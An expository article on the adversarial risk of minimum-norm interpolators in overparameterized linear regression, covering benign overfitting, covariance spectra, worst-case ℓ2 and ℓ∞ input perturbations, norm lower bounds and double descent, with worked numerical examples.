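# Adversarial risk of minimum-norm interpolators in overparameterized linear regression

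## Fitting noisy data exactly, and attacking the inputs

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of other numbers, the features. The weights are called coefficients. A model with more features than observations is overparameterized, and some choice of coefficients reproduces every observed response exactly, including the measurement noise. Such a coefficient vector is called an interpolator. Statistics textbooks have long used exact fits as their example of overfitting, which means fitting the existing data so closely that the model predicts new data badly. Since the late 2010s, however, theorists have proved that some interpolators of noisy data predict new cases nearly as well as the true coefficients would.

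Interest in exact fitting came from deep neural networks, which often fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. These networks are also known to give wrong answers when an image is changed too slightly for the eye to notice (Peng and Yang, 2026, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*). An adversarial attack is such a change, chosen to do as much damage as its size allows. Overparameterized linear regression is about the simplest setting in which exact fitting and adversarial attacks occur together, and most of the quantities involved have formulas.

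### The linear model and its many exact fits

Suppose there are n observations. The i-th has a feature vector xᵢ with p entries and a response

yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ,

where xᵢᵀθ is the sum of the features times their coefficients, θ is the true coefficient vector, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The observations are independent draws from one distribution, in which the features have mean zero. With the feature vectors as the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the responses and noise terms in vectors y and ε, the model reads y = Xθ + ε.

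A coefficient vector b interpolates the data when Xb = y, a system of n equations in p unknowns. If p exceeds n and the rows of X are linearly independent, which is the generic case, the system has infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to one solution gives another. These vectors v form a space of dimension p − n.

For example, if the only observation has features x = (3, 4) and response y = 5, the coefficients (0.6, 0.8) and (−5, 5) both fit it exactly, as does every other point (b₁, b₂) on the line 3b₁ + 4b₂ = 5.

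When the data are noisy, the true θ no longer fits them exactly. Since y = Xθ + ε, every interpolator b satisfies X(b − θ) = ε, so the error b − θ, applied to the training inputs, equals the noise. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) derives the smallest prediction error possible under this constraint, that of an ideal interpolator chosen with full knowledge of θ. This error is positive, but under mild conditions on the features it falls to zero as their number grows. Fitting noisy data exactly therefore need not ruin predictions, though it can, depending on which interpolator is chosen.

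The literature mostly takes the shortest. The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution of Xb = y with the smallest Euclidean length, and it has a closed form:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In the toy case this gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, whereas (−5, 5) has length about 7.1. By the formula, θ̂ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other interpolator equals θ̂ plus some nonzero v perpendicular to all of those inputs, so by Pythagoras it is longer than θ̂.

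There is also a practical reason to choose θ̂: gradient descent, which is widely used in machine learning, converges to it from a starting point of zero without any explicit constraint on the norm. For squared error, each step adds to the coefficient vector b a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a weighted sum of training inputs. If the algorithm starts from zero and its steps are small enough to converge, it therefore stays in the span of the training inputs, and θ̂ is the only exact fit in that span. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. From another starting point, gradient descent converges to the interpolator nearest to that point, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note in their survey, *Deep learning*.

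The same vector is the limit of ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the coefficients, as the weight on the penalty shrinks to zero. Many papers therefore call the method "ridgeless" regression. Other algorithms can favour other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) notes that Adam, a widely used neural network optimiser, is known in various regimes to select the exact fit whose largest coefficient is smallest. The paper also notes that the large majority of theory concerns the Euclidean norm, partly because the minimum-norm fit has no closed form for most other norms.

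### Standard risk and the covariance spectrum

Standard risk is the expected squared gap between the prediction and the noiseless response on a fresh, unaltered input x₀:

R(θ̂) = E[(x₀ᵀθ̂ − x₀ᵀθ)²] = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ),

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the features. Papers differ in what else they average over. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average over the noise in the responses, for example, while others state bounds that hold with high probability over the whole training set.

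The matrix Σ is easier to read after a rotation. Every data distribution with a covariance has principal directions, perpendicular to one another, along which the data are uncorrelated. The variances along them are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Σ, and the list of these is the covariance spectrum. With coefficients written in the same directions, standard risk becomes a weighted sum of squared errors:

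R(θ̂) = Σᵢ λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)².

An error of 1 in a coefficient whose direction has variance 1 adds 1 to the risk. The same error in a direction with variance 0.001 adds only 0.001, because new inputs rarely extend far enough in that direction for the error to change the prediction much. An interpolator has to fit the noise, and the resulting coefficient errors add least to this risk when they lie in low-variance directions.

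### When overfitting is benign

Overfitting is benign when the standard risk of an interpolator of noisy data tends to zero as n grows; Barzilai and Shamir call this the standard notion in the literature. To see when it happens, substitute y = Xθ + ε into the closed form:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The term with θ is the projection of the true vector onto the span of the training inputs, which is what the method would return on noiseless data. The term with ε is the shortest vector that fits the noise alone. Both terms contribute to the risk, and the contribution from noise is new.

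Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, pinned it down to within constant factors. They assume that the features, once rotated to the principal directions and rescaled to variance 1, are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their result uses two measures of how many directions remain in the spectrum after the k largest eigenvalues:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

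Both are effective ranks, meaning that they count eigenvalues but give the small ones less weight. If m directions remain and have equal variance, both equal m. If a single direction holds nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1. Otherwise they can differ substantially, because r_k measures everything relative to the largest remaining eigenvalue. For example, if the remaining eigenvalues are a single 1 and 900 copies of 0.01, r_k is 10 but R_k is about 92. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

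The critical index is then

k* = min{k ≥ 0 : r_k ≥ bn},

for a constant b > 1 that depends only on how heavy the tails of the features are. It cuts the spectrum at the earliest point after which the remaining directions amount to more than about n. The directions beyond the cut are the covariance tail, and the sum of their eigenvalues is the tail sum T. If k* is at most a certain fraction of n, the noise contributes to the standard risk an amount of order

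σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* is larger than that fraction, or if no such cut exists, the expected risk is at least a constant multiple of σ².

The term k*/n comes from estimating the k* high-variance directions. Ordinary least squares with k coefficients and n observations has an error of order σ²k/n, and this part of the interpolator's error has the same form, with k* in place of k. When k* is small relative to n, there is enough data to estimate those directions well.

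The term n/R_{k*} reflects the risk added by fitting the noise, as a rough calculation shows. Because the tail is long and fairly flat, the tail parts of the n training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has squared length of about T. Adding εⱼ/T times the tail part of xⱼ to the coefficients therefore fits the noise εⱼ in observation j and barely disturbs the fit to the other observations. Over all n observations, these additions give the i-th tail coefficient a random error with variance of about nσ²λᵢ/T². Standard risk weights this variance by λᵢ, so the total over the tail is σ²n(Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ²)/T², which equals σ²n/R_{k*}. When many tail directions have similar variance, each coefficient absorbs only a small part of the noise, and the noise has very little effect on the prediction at a new input. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*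 (2023) similarly describes a large effective rank as allowing the harm from overfitting to be spread evenly. It also shows that, when the effective rank is large, the interpolator predicts nearly as well as the best-tuned ridge regression, whether or not either of them can learn the target.

With 100 observations, 5 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, the critical index is 5 for any b up to 100. The formula gives 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06, so the noise adds about 6% of σ² to the risk, up to constants. By contrast, Bartlett and colleagues show that when a model has as many features as observations, all of variance 1, the risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² however large n becomes. That model can also fit the noise, but it has no low-variance directions to absorb it.

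Low noise cost does not help if the signal is lost, and the tail matters here as well. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, bound the signal's contribution to the risk, up to constants, by

Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ² + (T/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ.

The first sum arises because the interpolator learns essentially nothing about θ in the tail, so any part of the true response that depends on tail directions becomes error. The second measures the distortion of the high-variance coefficients. The tail acts on them like a ridge penalty of size T, shrinking them towards zero even though the fit includes no explicit penalty. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this effect self-induced regularization. It adds little error when T is small compared with n.

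Benign overfitting needs a few high-variance directions that carry most of the signal, followed by a tail with far more than n directions but only a modest total variance. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero. These conditions are in tension because the tail must be long and flat enough to hide the noise, while the sum of all the eigenvalues must stay small relative to n.

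### Attacks on new inputs

Everything so far assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Now let an adversary interfere. Training is over and the training data are untouched. A new input x₀ arrives, and before the model makes its prediction the adversary adds a change Δ, of size at most δ in some norm, picked to make the squared error as large as possible. Adversarial risk is the resulting expected error:

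R_adv(θ̂) = E[ max_{‖Δ‖≤δ} ((x₀ + Δ)ᵀθ̂ − x₀ᵀθ)² ].

The attack radius is δ, and at δ = 0 the definition reduces to standard risk. The adversary is strong because it knows the input, the fitted coefficients and the right answer.

Most of the literature covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation Δ to δ, so changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others. An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to δ at once. For the same δ, an ℓ∞ attack can therefore move the input much further when there are many features. With p = 10,000 features and δ = 0.01, it can move the input by a Euclidean distance of 1, a hundred times further than an ℓ2 attack can.

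Papers differ in the target they use to define adversarial risk. The formula above compares the prediction with the noiseless response at the original input, x₀ᵀθ. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, use this convention for ℓ2 attacks, and Peng and Yang describe it as widely adopted. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, instead measure the gap to the noisy response y₀. Without an attack, this only adds σ² to the standard risk. Under attack, the difference is no longer exactly σ², because the noise also enters a term that multiplies the ordinary error by the strength of the attack. Comparing numbers across papers therefore requires checking which target each one uses.

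Under either convention, the target stays fixed when the input is perturbed, so even a model with the true coefficients θ makes errors. Its prediction on a perturbed input is off by Δᵀθ. An ℓ2 attack can make this error as large as δ‖θ‖ by pointing Δ along θ, so the true coefficients have an ℓ2 adversarial risk of δ²‖θ‖² against the noiseless target. This is the fair baseline for an estimate of θ, and any risk well above it comes from the fit. It is not the lowest possible risk. A model that predicts zero for every input has learned nothing, but attacks cannot change its predictions, so its risk is θᵀΣθ at every radius.

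A benign interpolator θ̂ can have a standard risk close to zero, the risk of θ, and still be a very different vector from θ. Errors in the covariance tail add little to standard risk because ordinary inputs vary so little there. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget, however, can push as far along a tail direction as along any other. Earlier work on neural networks by Bubeck and colleagues had linked robustness to having many parameters, and Hao and Zhang remark that this work would have led one to expect overparameterization with benign overfitting to help. If ‖θ‖ stays bounded and the standard risk of θ̂ goes to zero, does its adversarial risk settle near the baseline, as it would if θ̂ were converging to θ, or does the noise it has fitted keep that risk higher, perhaps without any limit? And how far does the answer depend on the spectrum, the amount of noise and the norm that constrains the attack?

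## How the worst-case error follows from the size of the coefficients

Adding Δ to any input changes a linear model's prediction by Δᵀθ̂. An adversary maximizes the error by making Δᵀθ̂ as large as the attack radius δ allows and giving it the same sign as the existing error. The largest possible value is δ times a norm of θ̂, so an interpolator's robustness depends on the size of its coefficient vector. When the data are noisy, that size has a lower bound that holds for every exact fit.

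### The worst change to a single input

Let e = x₀ᵀθ̂ − x₀ᵀθ be the error before the attack, so that e + Δᵀθ̂ is the error after it. Suppose the adversary must keep the ℓ_s norm of Δ, which is (Σⱼ |Δⱼ|^s)^(1/s), at or below δ. Let q be the number for which 1/s + 1/q = 1. The ℓ_q norm is then the dual norm of the attack. For ℓ2 attacks it is the Euclidean length again. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Hölder's inequality bounds the product of two vectors by the product of such a pair of norms:

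|Δᵀθ̂| ≤ ‖Δ‖_s ‖θ̂‖_q ≤ δ‖θ̂‖_q.

For s = 2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For s = ∞ it holds because each feature moves by at most δ, so the sum Σⱼ Δⱼθ̂ⱼ is at most δ Σⱼ |θ̂ⱼ|. The triangle inequality then gives |e + Δᵀθ̂| ≤ |e| + δ‖θ̂‖_q, so the squared error after any allowed change is at most (|e| + δ‖θ̂‖_q)².

The adversary can reach this bound. It takes a change of size δ for which Hölder's inequality is an equality and Δᵀθ̂ has the same sign as e. With ± standing for the sign of e (either sign will do if e is zero), the optimal attacks are

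ℓ2: Δ = ± δ θ̂ / ‖θ̂‖₂  and  ℓ∞: Δⱼ = ± δ sign(θ̂ⱼ) for every feature j.

Multiplying each by θ̂ gives ± δ‖θ̂‖₂ and ± δ‖θ̂‖₁, as required. Hence

max over ‖Δ‖_s ≤ δ of (e + Δᵀθ̂)² = (|e| + δ‖θ̂‖_q)².

Ribeiro and Schön prove this identity for every s from 1 to ∞, with the noisy response y₀ as the target. The same proof covers both conventions, because the choice of target only changes what e stands for. They also point out that the fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on neural networks, replaces the network with a linear approximation and then applies the ℓ∞ construction. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) credits Xing and colleagues with an earlier version for Gaussian data. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, state the identity for an arbitrary norm. The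 dual norm is defined as the largest value of Δᵀθ̂ over changes Δ of norm at most 1, so this general version needs little further proof.

The optimal attack is the same for every input except for its sign, so an adversary who knows θ̂ can compute it once and needs the right answer only to choose the sign. The choice of sign matters little when δ‖θ̂‖_q is much larger than the ordinary error |e|, because the wrong sign still leaves an error of δ‖θ̂‖_q − |e|.

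Random noise of the same size changes the prediction far less. If Δ has Euclidean length δ and a uniformly random direction, the root-mean-square change in the prediction is δ‖θ̂‖₂/√p. With 10,000 features, this is a hundredth of the change caused by the optimal ℓ2 attack. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) describes the underlying geometry. The minimum-norm interpolator lies in the span of the n training inputs, so only the part of Δ inside that span affects the prediction. In an overparameterized model, most directions lie largely outside it. Effective adversarial directions are therefore rare, but anyone who has the coefficients can easily find one.

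### From single inputs to adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the average of this worst squared error over new inputs. Expanding the square gives

R_adv(θ̂) = R + 2δ‖θ̂‖_q E|e| + δ²‖θ̂‖_q²,

where R = E[e²] is the standard risk. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. For an upper bound, use the fact that the mean absolute error is at most the root-mean-square error, E|e| ≤ √R. Together,

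R + δ²‖θ̂‖_q² ≤ R_adv(θ̂) ≤ (√R + δ‖θ̂‖_q)² ≤ 2(R + δ²‖θ̂‖_q²).

The last step uses the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Adversarial risk is therefore between one and two times R + δ²‖θ̂‖_q². Ribeiro and Schön derive these bounds for the noisy target, and Hao and Zhang derive them for the noiseless target under ℓ2 attacks. Neither derivation assumes anything about the input distribution beyond finite variance.

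The middle bound, (√R + δ‖θ̂‖_q)², is also the exact worst-case error for a different adversary, which Stefansson and colleagues consider. This adversary may change some inputs by more than δ and others by less, provided the root-mean-square size of the changes over the data set stays within δ. Its best strategy is to make each change proportional to the error already present at that input, so the largest changes are made where the model's error is already largest.

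For Gaussian inputs there is an exact formula for the original adversary as well. The error e = x₀ᵀ(θ̂ − θ) is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance R, and the mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2R/π). Therefore

R_adv(θ̂) = R + 2δ‖θ̂‖_q √(2R/π) + δ²‖θ̂‖_q².

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives this for ℓ2 attacks on independent features of equal variance. It includes the noise variance in both risks and divides both by p. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) gives the formula for any attack norm and any covariance, with error measured against the noiseless response. A second paper with the same main title (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) measures error against the noisy response, which replaces every R above with R + σ².

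When R = 0.01, ‖θ̂‖_q = 3 and δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.10, the exact Gaussian value is about 0.148, the middle bound is 0.16 and the cruder upper bound is 0.20. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that for Gaussian inputs the middle bound is at most 1.1124 times the true value.

They also use the formula to find when the true coefficients are themselves the most robust choice. The middle term grows with √R, which rises steeply as soon as the coefficients leave θ, so for small attacks a departure costs more than a shorter vector saves. For ℓ2 attacks, θ has the lowest adversarial risk of all linear predictors as long as

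δ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖θ‖₂ / √(Σᵢ θᵢ²/λᵢ).

When all features have variance 1, this threshold is about 0.80. It is much lower if θ has sizeable components in low-variance directions. Below the threshold, the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂² is the best any linear method could achieve, even with unlimited data.

For a benign interpolator, R tends to zero, so the difference between the adversarial risk and δ²‖θ̂‖_q² also tends to zero as long as δ‖θ̂‖_q stays bounded. If δ‖θ̂‖_q grows without bound, so does the adversarial risk, even if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. Under ℓ2 attacks, the adversarial risk therefore settles near the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂² exactly when ‖θ̂‖₂ settles near ‖θ‖₂. The same holds for ℓ∞ attacks with the ℓ1 norm in place of the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ1 norm can be up to √p times as large.

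### Signal and noise in the squared length

By its closed form, the minimum-norm interpolator has squared length yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which can be computed straight from the data. As before, the interpolator is the sum of a signal part Pθ, the projection of θ onto the span of the training inputs, and a noise part Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. Now hold the inputs fixed and average the squared length over the noise. The cross term between the two parts has mean zero because ε does. The squared length of the noise part is εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, and since the noise terms are independent with variance σ², its mean is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. That sum is the trace, tr. So

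E‖θ̂‖₂² = ‖Pθ‖₂² + σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹),

a decomposition that Ribeiro and Schön state in slightly different notation.

A projection cannot increase a vector's ℓ2 norm, so the signal part is at most ‖θ‖₂². Hao and Zhang conclude that an interpolator of noiseless data is always robust if θ is, and that any serious vulnerability must come from fitting noise. This holds for ℓ2 attacks, the kind they study, but not necessarily for ℓ∞ attacks, because a projection can increase the ℓ1 norm. For example, if θ = (1, 0) and the only training input is (2, 1), the noiseless response is 2 and the minimum-norm fit is (0.8, 0.4). This fit has a smaller ℓ2 norm than θ (about 0.89 versus 1) but a larger ℓ1 norm (1.2 versus 1).

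The noise part has no such upper bound. The trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the sum of 1/μ over the n eigenvalues μ of XXᵀ, so a single eigenvalue close to zero makes it very large. Small eigenvalues occur when some combination of the training inputs nearly cancels, for instance when two inputs are almost identical. If noise makes the responses to those two inputs differ, an exact fit needs large coefficients to produce that difference from the small discrepancy between the inputs.

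### An example with two observations

This example has four features and true coefficients θ = (1, 0, 0, 0). The two training inputs are (1, 0.1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1, 0). Each has a small feature that is zero in the other. Only the first feature affects the response, and it equals 1 in both inputs, so both noiseless responses are 1. The noise is +0.5 in the first observation and −0.5 in the second, so the recorded responses are 1.5 and 0.5.

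The minimum-norm interpolator is about (0.995, 5.05, −4.95, 0). Its first coefficient is nearly correct, but its second and third are large because they fit the noise. Those features are only 0.1 in size, so each needs a coefficient of about 5 to fit a noise term of 0.5. The signal part of the fit is about (0.995, 0.05, 0.05, 0), which is slightly shorter than θ. The noise part is (0, 5, −5, 0), which contributes 50 of the total squared length of about 51. The fitted vector therefore has length about 7.1, compared with 1 for θ.

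Now consider a new input with a small feature of its own, (1, 0, 0, 0.1). The true response is 1 and the prediction is 0.995, which is an excellent fit by ordinary standards. The large coefficients don't affect this prediction because the input is zero in the second and third features.

An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, about a tenth of the length of this input, moves the prediction by 0.1 × 7.14, or about 0.71. Since the prediction is already slightly low, the optimal attack pushes it down. It changes the input by about (−0.014, −0.071, 0.069, 0), which lowers the prediction to 0.28 and raises the squared error from about 0.00002 to 0.52. With the true coefficients, the worst attack of that radius would produce a squared error of only 0.01. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 has a larger effect on the fit. Because the ℓ1 norm of the fit is about 11, the prediction falls by 1.1, to about −0.1.

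Changing the fourth feature doesn't change the prediction, because no training input used that feature and so its coefficient is zero. An adversary who knew the new input but not the fitted coefficients might well change this feature first, since it is the only small feature the input has.

The damage depends partly on the signs of the noise terms. If both had been +0.5, the fit could have absorbed them by raising the first coefficient to about 1.5, and the noise part would have had a squared length of only 0.25. When each noise term is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, matching and opposite signs are equally likely, and the average squared length is about 25.1. The formula gives the same value, since σ² is 0.25 here and the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is about 100.5.

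### A floor for every exact fit

One might hope that suitable training inputs would keep the noise part small. There is a limit to this, and it follows from a short inequality. For positive numbers μ₁, …, μₙ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

n² = (Σᵢ √μᵢ · 1/√μᵢ)² ≤ (Σᵢ μᵢ)(Σᵢ 1/μᵢ).

Applied to the eigenvalues of A = XXᵀ, this reads tr(A⁻¹) ≥ n²/tr(A). The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are the squared lengths of the training inputs, so tr(A) = nm², where m² is their mean squared length. It follows that

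σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) ≥ σ²n/m².

Equality holds when the training inputs are perpendicular to one another and equally long. The interpolator can then fit each noise term separately, which adds as little as possible to the squared length of its coefficient vector. But it has n noise terms to fit, so even in this case the squared length grows in proportion to n.

Peng and Yang point out that showing one interpolator is vulnerable does not rule out a more robust exact fit. For linear models, the lower bound on coefficient size largely settles this question. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest Euclidean norm for every draw of the noise, so every other interpolator also has an expected squared norm of at least σ²n/m². This includes interpolators chosen with full knowledge of θ, whose standard risk may be as low as exact fitting permits. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its Euclidean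 norm, so the same lower bound applies under ℓ∞ attacks.

The floor is easiest to read with the attack measured against the inputs. Ribeiro and Schön note that the units of the features matter: dividing every feature by 10 multiplies the fitted coefficients by 10 and leaves all predictions unchanged, but an attack of fixed radius δ now moves the predictions ten times as far. So let δ = ρm, where ρ is the size of an ℓ2 attack as a fraction of the root-mean-square input length. The units cancel, and the attack adds at least

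δ² · σ²n/m² = ρ²σ²n

to the expected squared error of any interpolator. With 10,000 observations, an attack of 1% of the typical input length adds at least σ², as much as the noise variance itself. With a million observations, the same relative attack adds at least 100σ².

Dohmatob and Scetbon call an attack genuinely small if the ratio of its size to the average input length goes to zero as the dimension grows. Such attacks can make the error of every interpolator grow without bound. For example, if σ² is fixed and ρ falls as n^(−1/4), the added error still grows at least as fast as √n.

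The floor exceeds the baseline δ²‖θ‖₂² once σ²n/m² is larger than ‖θ‖₂². The average of m² over training sets is the total variance of the features, Σᵢλᵢ, so the average of σ²n/m² is at least σ²n/Σᵢλᵢ. One of the conditions for benign overfitting is that r₀/n tends to zero, and r₀ equals this total variance when the largest eigenvalue is scaled to 1. If σ² and ‖θ‖₂ are fixed, the same condition therefore makes the norm of every interpolator grow without bound, and with it the expected adversarial risk at any fixed ℓ2 radius.

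In some cases the floor is close to the actual length of the fit. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, consider inputs of about unit length pointing in random directions, with responses of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips. The responses are pure noise with σ² = 1, so the floor on the root-mean-square length of the fit is about √n. Bubeck et al. show that when the number of features is a sufficiently large multiple of n, the minimum-norm interpolator has length at most √(2n) with high probability. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proves a lower bound of the same order in n that holds with high probability over the data, rather than on average over the noise. For unit-length inputs, the bound also covers models that fit the data only approximately, provided their training error is well below σ².

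In the two-observation example, the lower bound is only about 0.5, while the actual average is 25.1. The two inputs are nearly parallel, so most of their length is in a direction that cannot separate the two noise terms. Data with a few strong directions generally have the same property, and Hao and Zhang obtain a sharper bound for them by replacing the total variance with the tail sum T.

The floor also helps to explain why overparameterization protects linear models less than research on neural networks might suggest. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n noisy responses must have a slope of at least order √(n/k) somewhere, when inputs have about unit length. Each neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. In July 2026 Shmalo, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this up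 to a logarithmic factor for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, including ReLU networks. With about n neurons, a network can use one neuron for each observation and keep its slope bounded. A linear model is equivalent to a single neuron however many features it has, and for k = 1 the law gives a lower bound of order √n, the same as the floor.

Under a related law, which Shmalo attributes to Bubeck and Sellke, the minimum slope of a model with P parameters and d input dimensions is of order √(nd/P), up to logarithmic factors and under some conditions on the model and data. In a linear model, P equals d. Each new feature adds one parameter for fitting the noise but also one dimension for the adversary to use, so the ratio d/P stays at 1.

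More features can still help if they make the inputs longer while δ stays the same. When every feature has variance 1, the root-mean-square input length is √p, so the radius δ is a fraction δ/√p of that length. The lower bound on the added error is then δ²σ²n/p = δ²σ²/γ, which falls as γ, the ratio of features to observations, rises.

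## Independent features of equal variance: exact limits as features are added

The floor σ²n/m² tells us how short an exact fit could possibly be. When the features are independent and all have variance 1, so that Σ is the identity matrix, random matrix theory gives the actual length of the minimum-norm interpolator, and its standard risk as well. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together so that p/n tends to γ, and hold the length ‖θ‖ of the true coefficient vector fixed. For γ > 1 they prove that, with probability 1,

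R(θ̂) → ‖θ‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

‖θ̂‖₂² → ‖θ‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

Both left-hand sides are averages over the noise for given training inputs. The features need not be Gaussian, as long as they have a finite moment of order slightly above four. The limits depend on θ only through its length. Raising γ in this model therefore adds features without adding signal.

### Where the terms come from

The signal part of the fit is the projection of θ onto the span of the n training inputs. For Gaussian features, rotating the data leaves their distribution unchanged, so this span is equally likely to point in any direction. The projection therefore retains, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of θ and misses the remaining ‖θ‖²(1 − 1/γ). Since Σ is the identity, standard risk is the squared distance between θ̂ and θ, so the full missing amount is added to the risk.

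The noise part has expected squared length σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). An identity that Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, use in their proofs makes its size easy to estimate. Let Dᵢ be the distance from the i-th training input to the span of the other n − 1. Then

tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = Σᵢ 1/Dᵢ².

Dᵢ² is the squared length of the part of xᵢ that lies in the p − n + 1 directions perpendicular to all the other inputs. Each direction contributes about 1, so Dᵢ² is about p − n, and the n terms 1/Dᵢ² add up to about n/(p − n) = 1/(γ − 1). When γ is close to 1, every training input lies almost in the span of the others, and only large coefficients can fit the noise specific to it. When γ is large, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the noise term approaches the floor, which here is σ²/γ. The noise term is 11 times the floor at γ = 1.1, twice at γ = 2 and 1.11 times at γ = 10.

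The same noise term appears in both limits because every direction has variance 1. Overfitting is not benign here for the same reason, since without low-variance directions to absorb it, noise that lengthens θ̂ adds just as much to the standard risk. As γ grows, the noise term shrinks, but the missing signal approaches ‖θ‖². Benign overfitting requires r₀/n to tend to zero, and here it equals γ.

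A predictor that always answers zero has standard risk ‖θ‖², which makes it a useful yardstick. Hastie and colleagues point out that if ‖θ‖² ≤ σ², the interpolator does worse than this at every γ > 1. With a stronger signal it does better once γ exceeds ‖θ‖²/(‖θ‖² − σ²), and its standard risk is lowest at

γ = ‖θ‖/(‖θ‖ − σ).

Ribeiro and Schön print this location with a plus sign in the denominator, which looks like a misprint because it would put the minimum below γ = 1. Setting the derivative ‖θ‖²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)² to zero gives a minus sign.

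Substituting the minimizing γ into the limit gives a standard risk of ‖θ‖² − (‖θ‖ − σ)². For ‖θ‖² = 2 and σ² = 1, the minimum is 1.83 at γ ≈ 3.4, only about 9% better than predicting zero. Ordinary least squares with far fewer features than observations does much better, with a limiting risk of σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.11 at γ = 0.1. Hastie and colleagues find that the best γ can exceed 1 if the responses also depend on features missing from the model, because each added feature then accounts for some of the missing signal.

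### Double descent under attack

As γ rises towards 1, the standard risk of least squares grows without bound, and it falls again once γ passes 1. This second fall is the distinctive part of double descent. The squared length of θ̂ has a similar peak at γ = 1, so adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks does too. For Gaussian features, substituting both limits into the exact formula for adversarial risk gives the following values when ‖θ‖² = 2, σ² = 1 and δ = 1.

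| γ | Standard risk | Squared length of θ̂ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, the standard risk hardly changes, while the adversarial risk falls by half, almost entirely because the coefficient vector gets shorter. Hastie and colleagues give an intuitive reason why it does. If X gains a column and y stays the same, the old solution with a zero appended still fits, so the shortest solution cannot become longer. It usually becomes shorter because it can spread the fit over more coefficients.

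The numbers look less impressive beside two simple alternatives. The zero predictor has an adversarial risk of 2 at any radius. The true coefficients have δ²‖θ‖², which is also 2 when δ = 1. The interpolator does worse than both at every γ in the table, and in fact at every γ > 1. Adding the two limits gives

R(θ̂) + ‖θ̂‖₂² → ‖θ‖² + 2σ²/(γ − 1),

and for δ = 1 this sum is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. As γ grows, the risk comes down towards ‖θ‖² from above, since the interpolator itself is turning into the zero predictor. At γ = 10 its signal part has a tenth of the squared length of θ, and at γ = 100 a hundredth. So the second descent is mostly shrinkage towards predicting nothing. Deliberate shrinkage can do better: at δ = 1, halving the true coefficients gives an adversarial risk of about 1.8.

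A much weaker attack leads to a similar conclusion in this example. With δ = 0.1, the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.02, while the interpolator's stays above 2 at every γ > 1 because its advantage over the zero predictor is small even without an attack.

In the geometry that Rocks and Mehta describe, the protection and the loss of signal both come from the directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. Attacks along these directions have no effect, and the model has learned nothing about θ along them.

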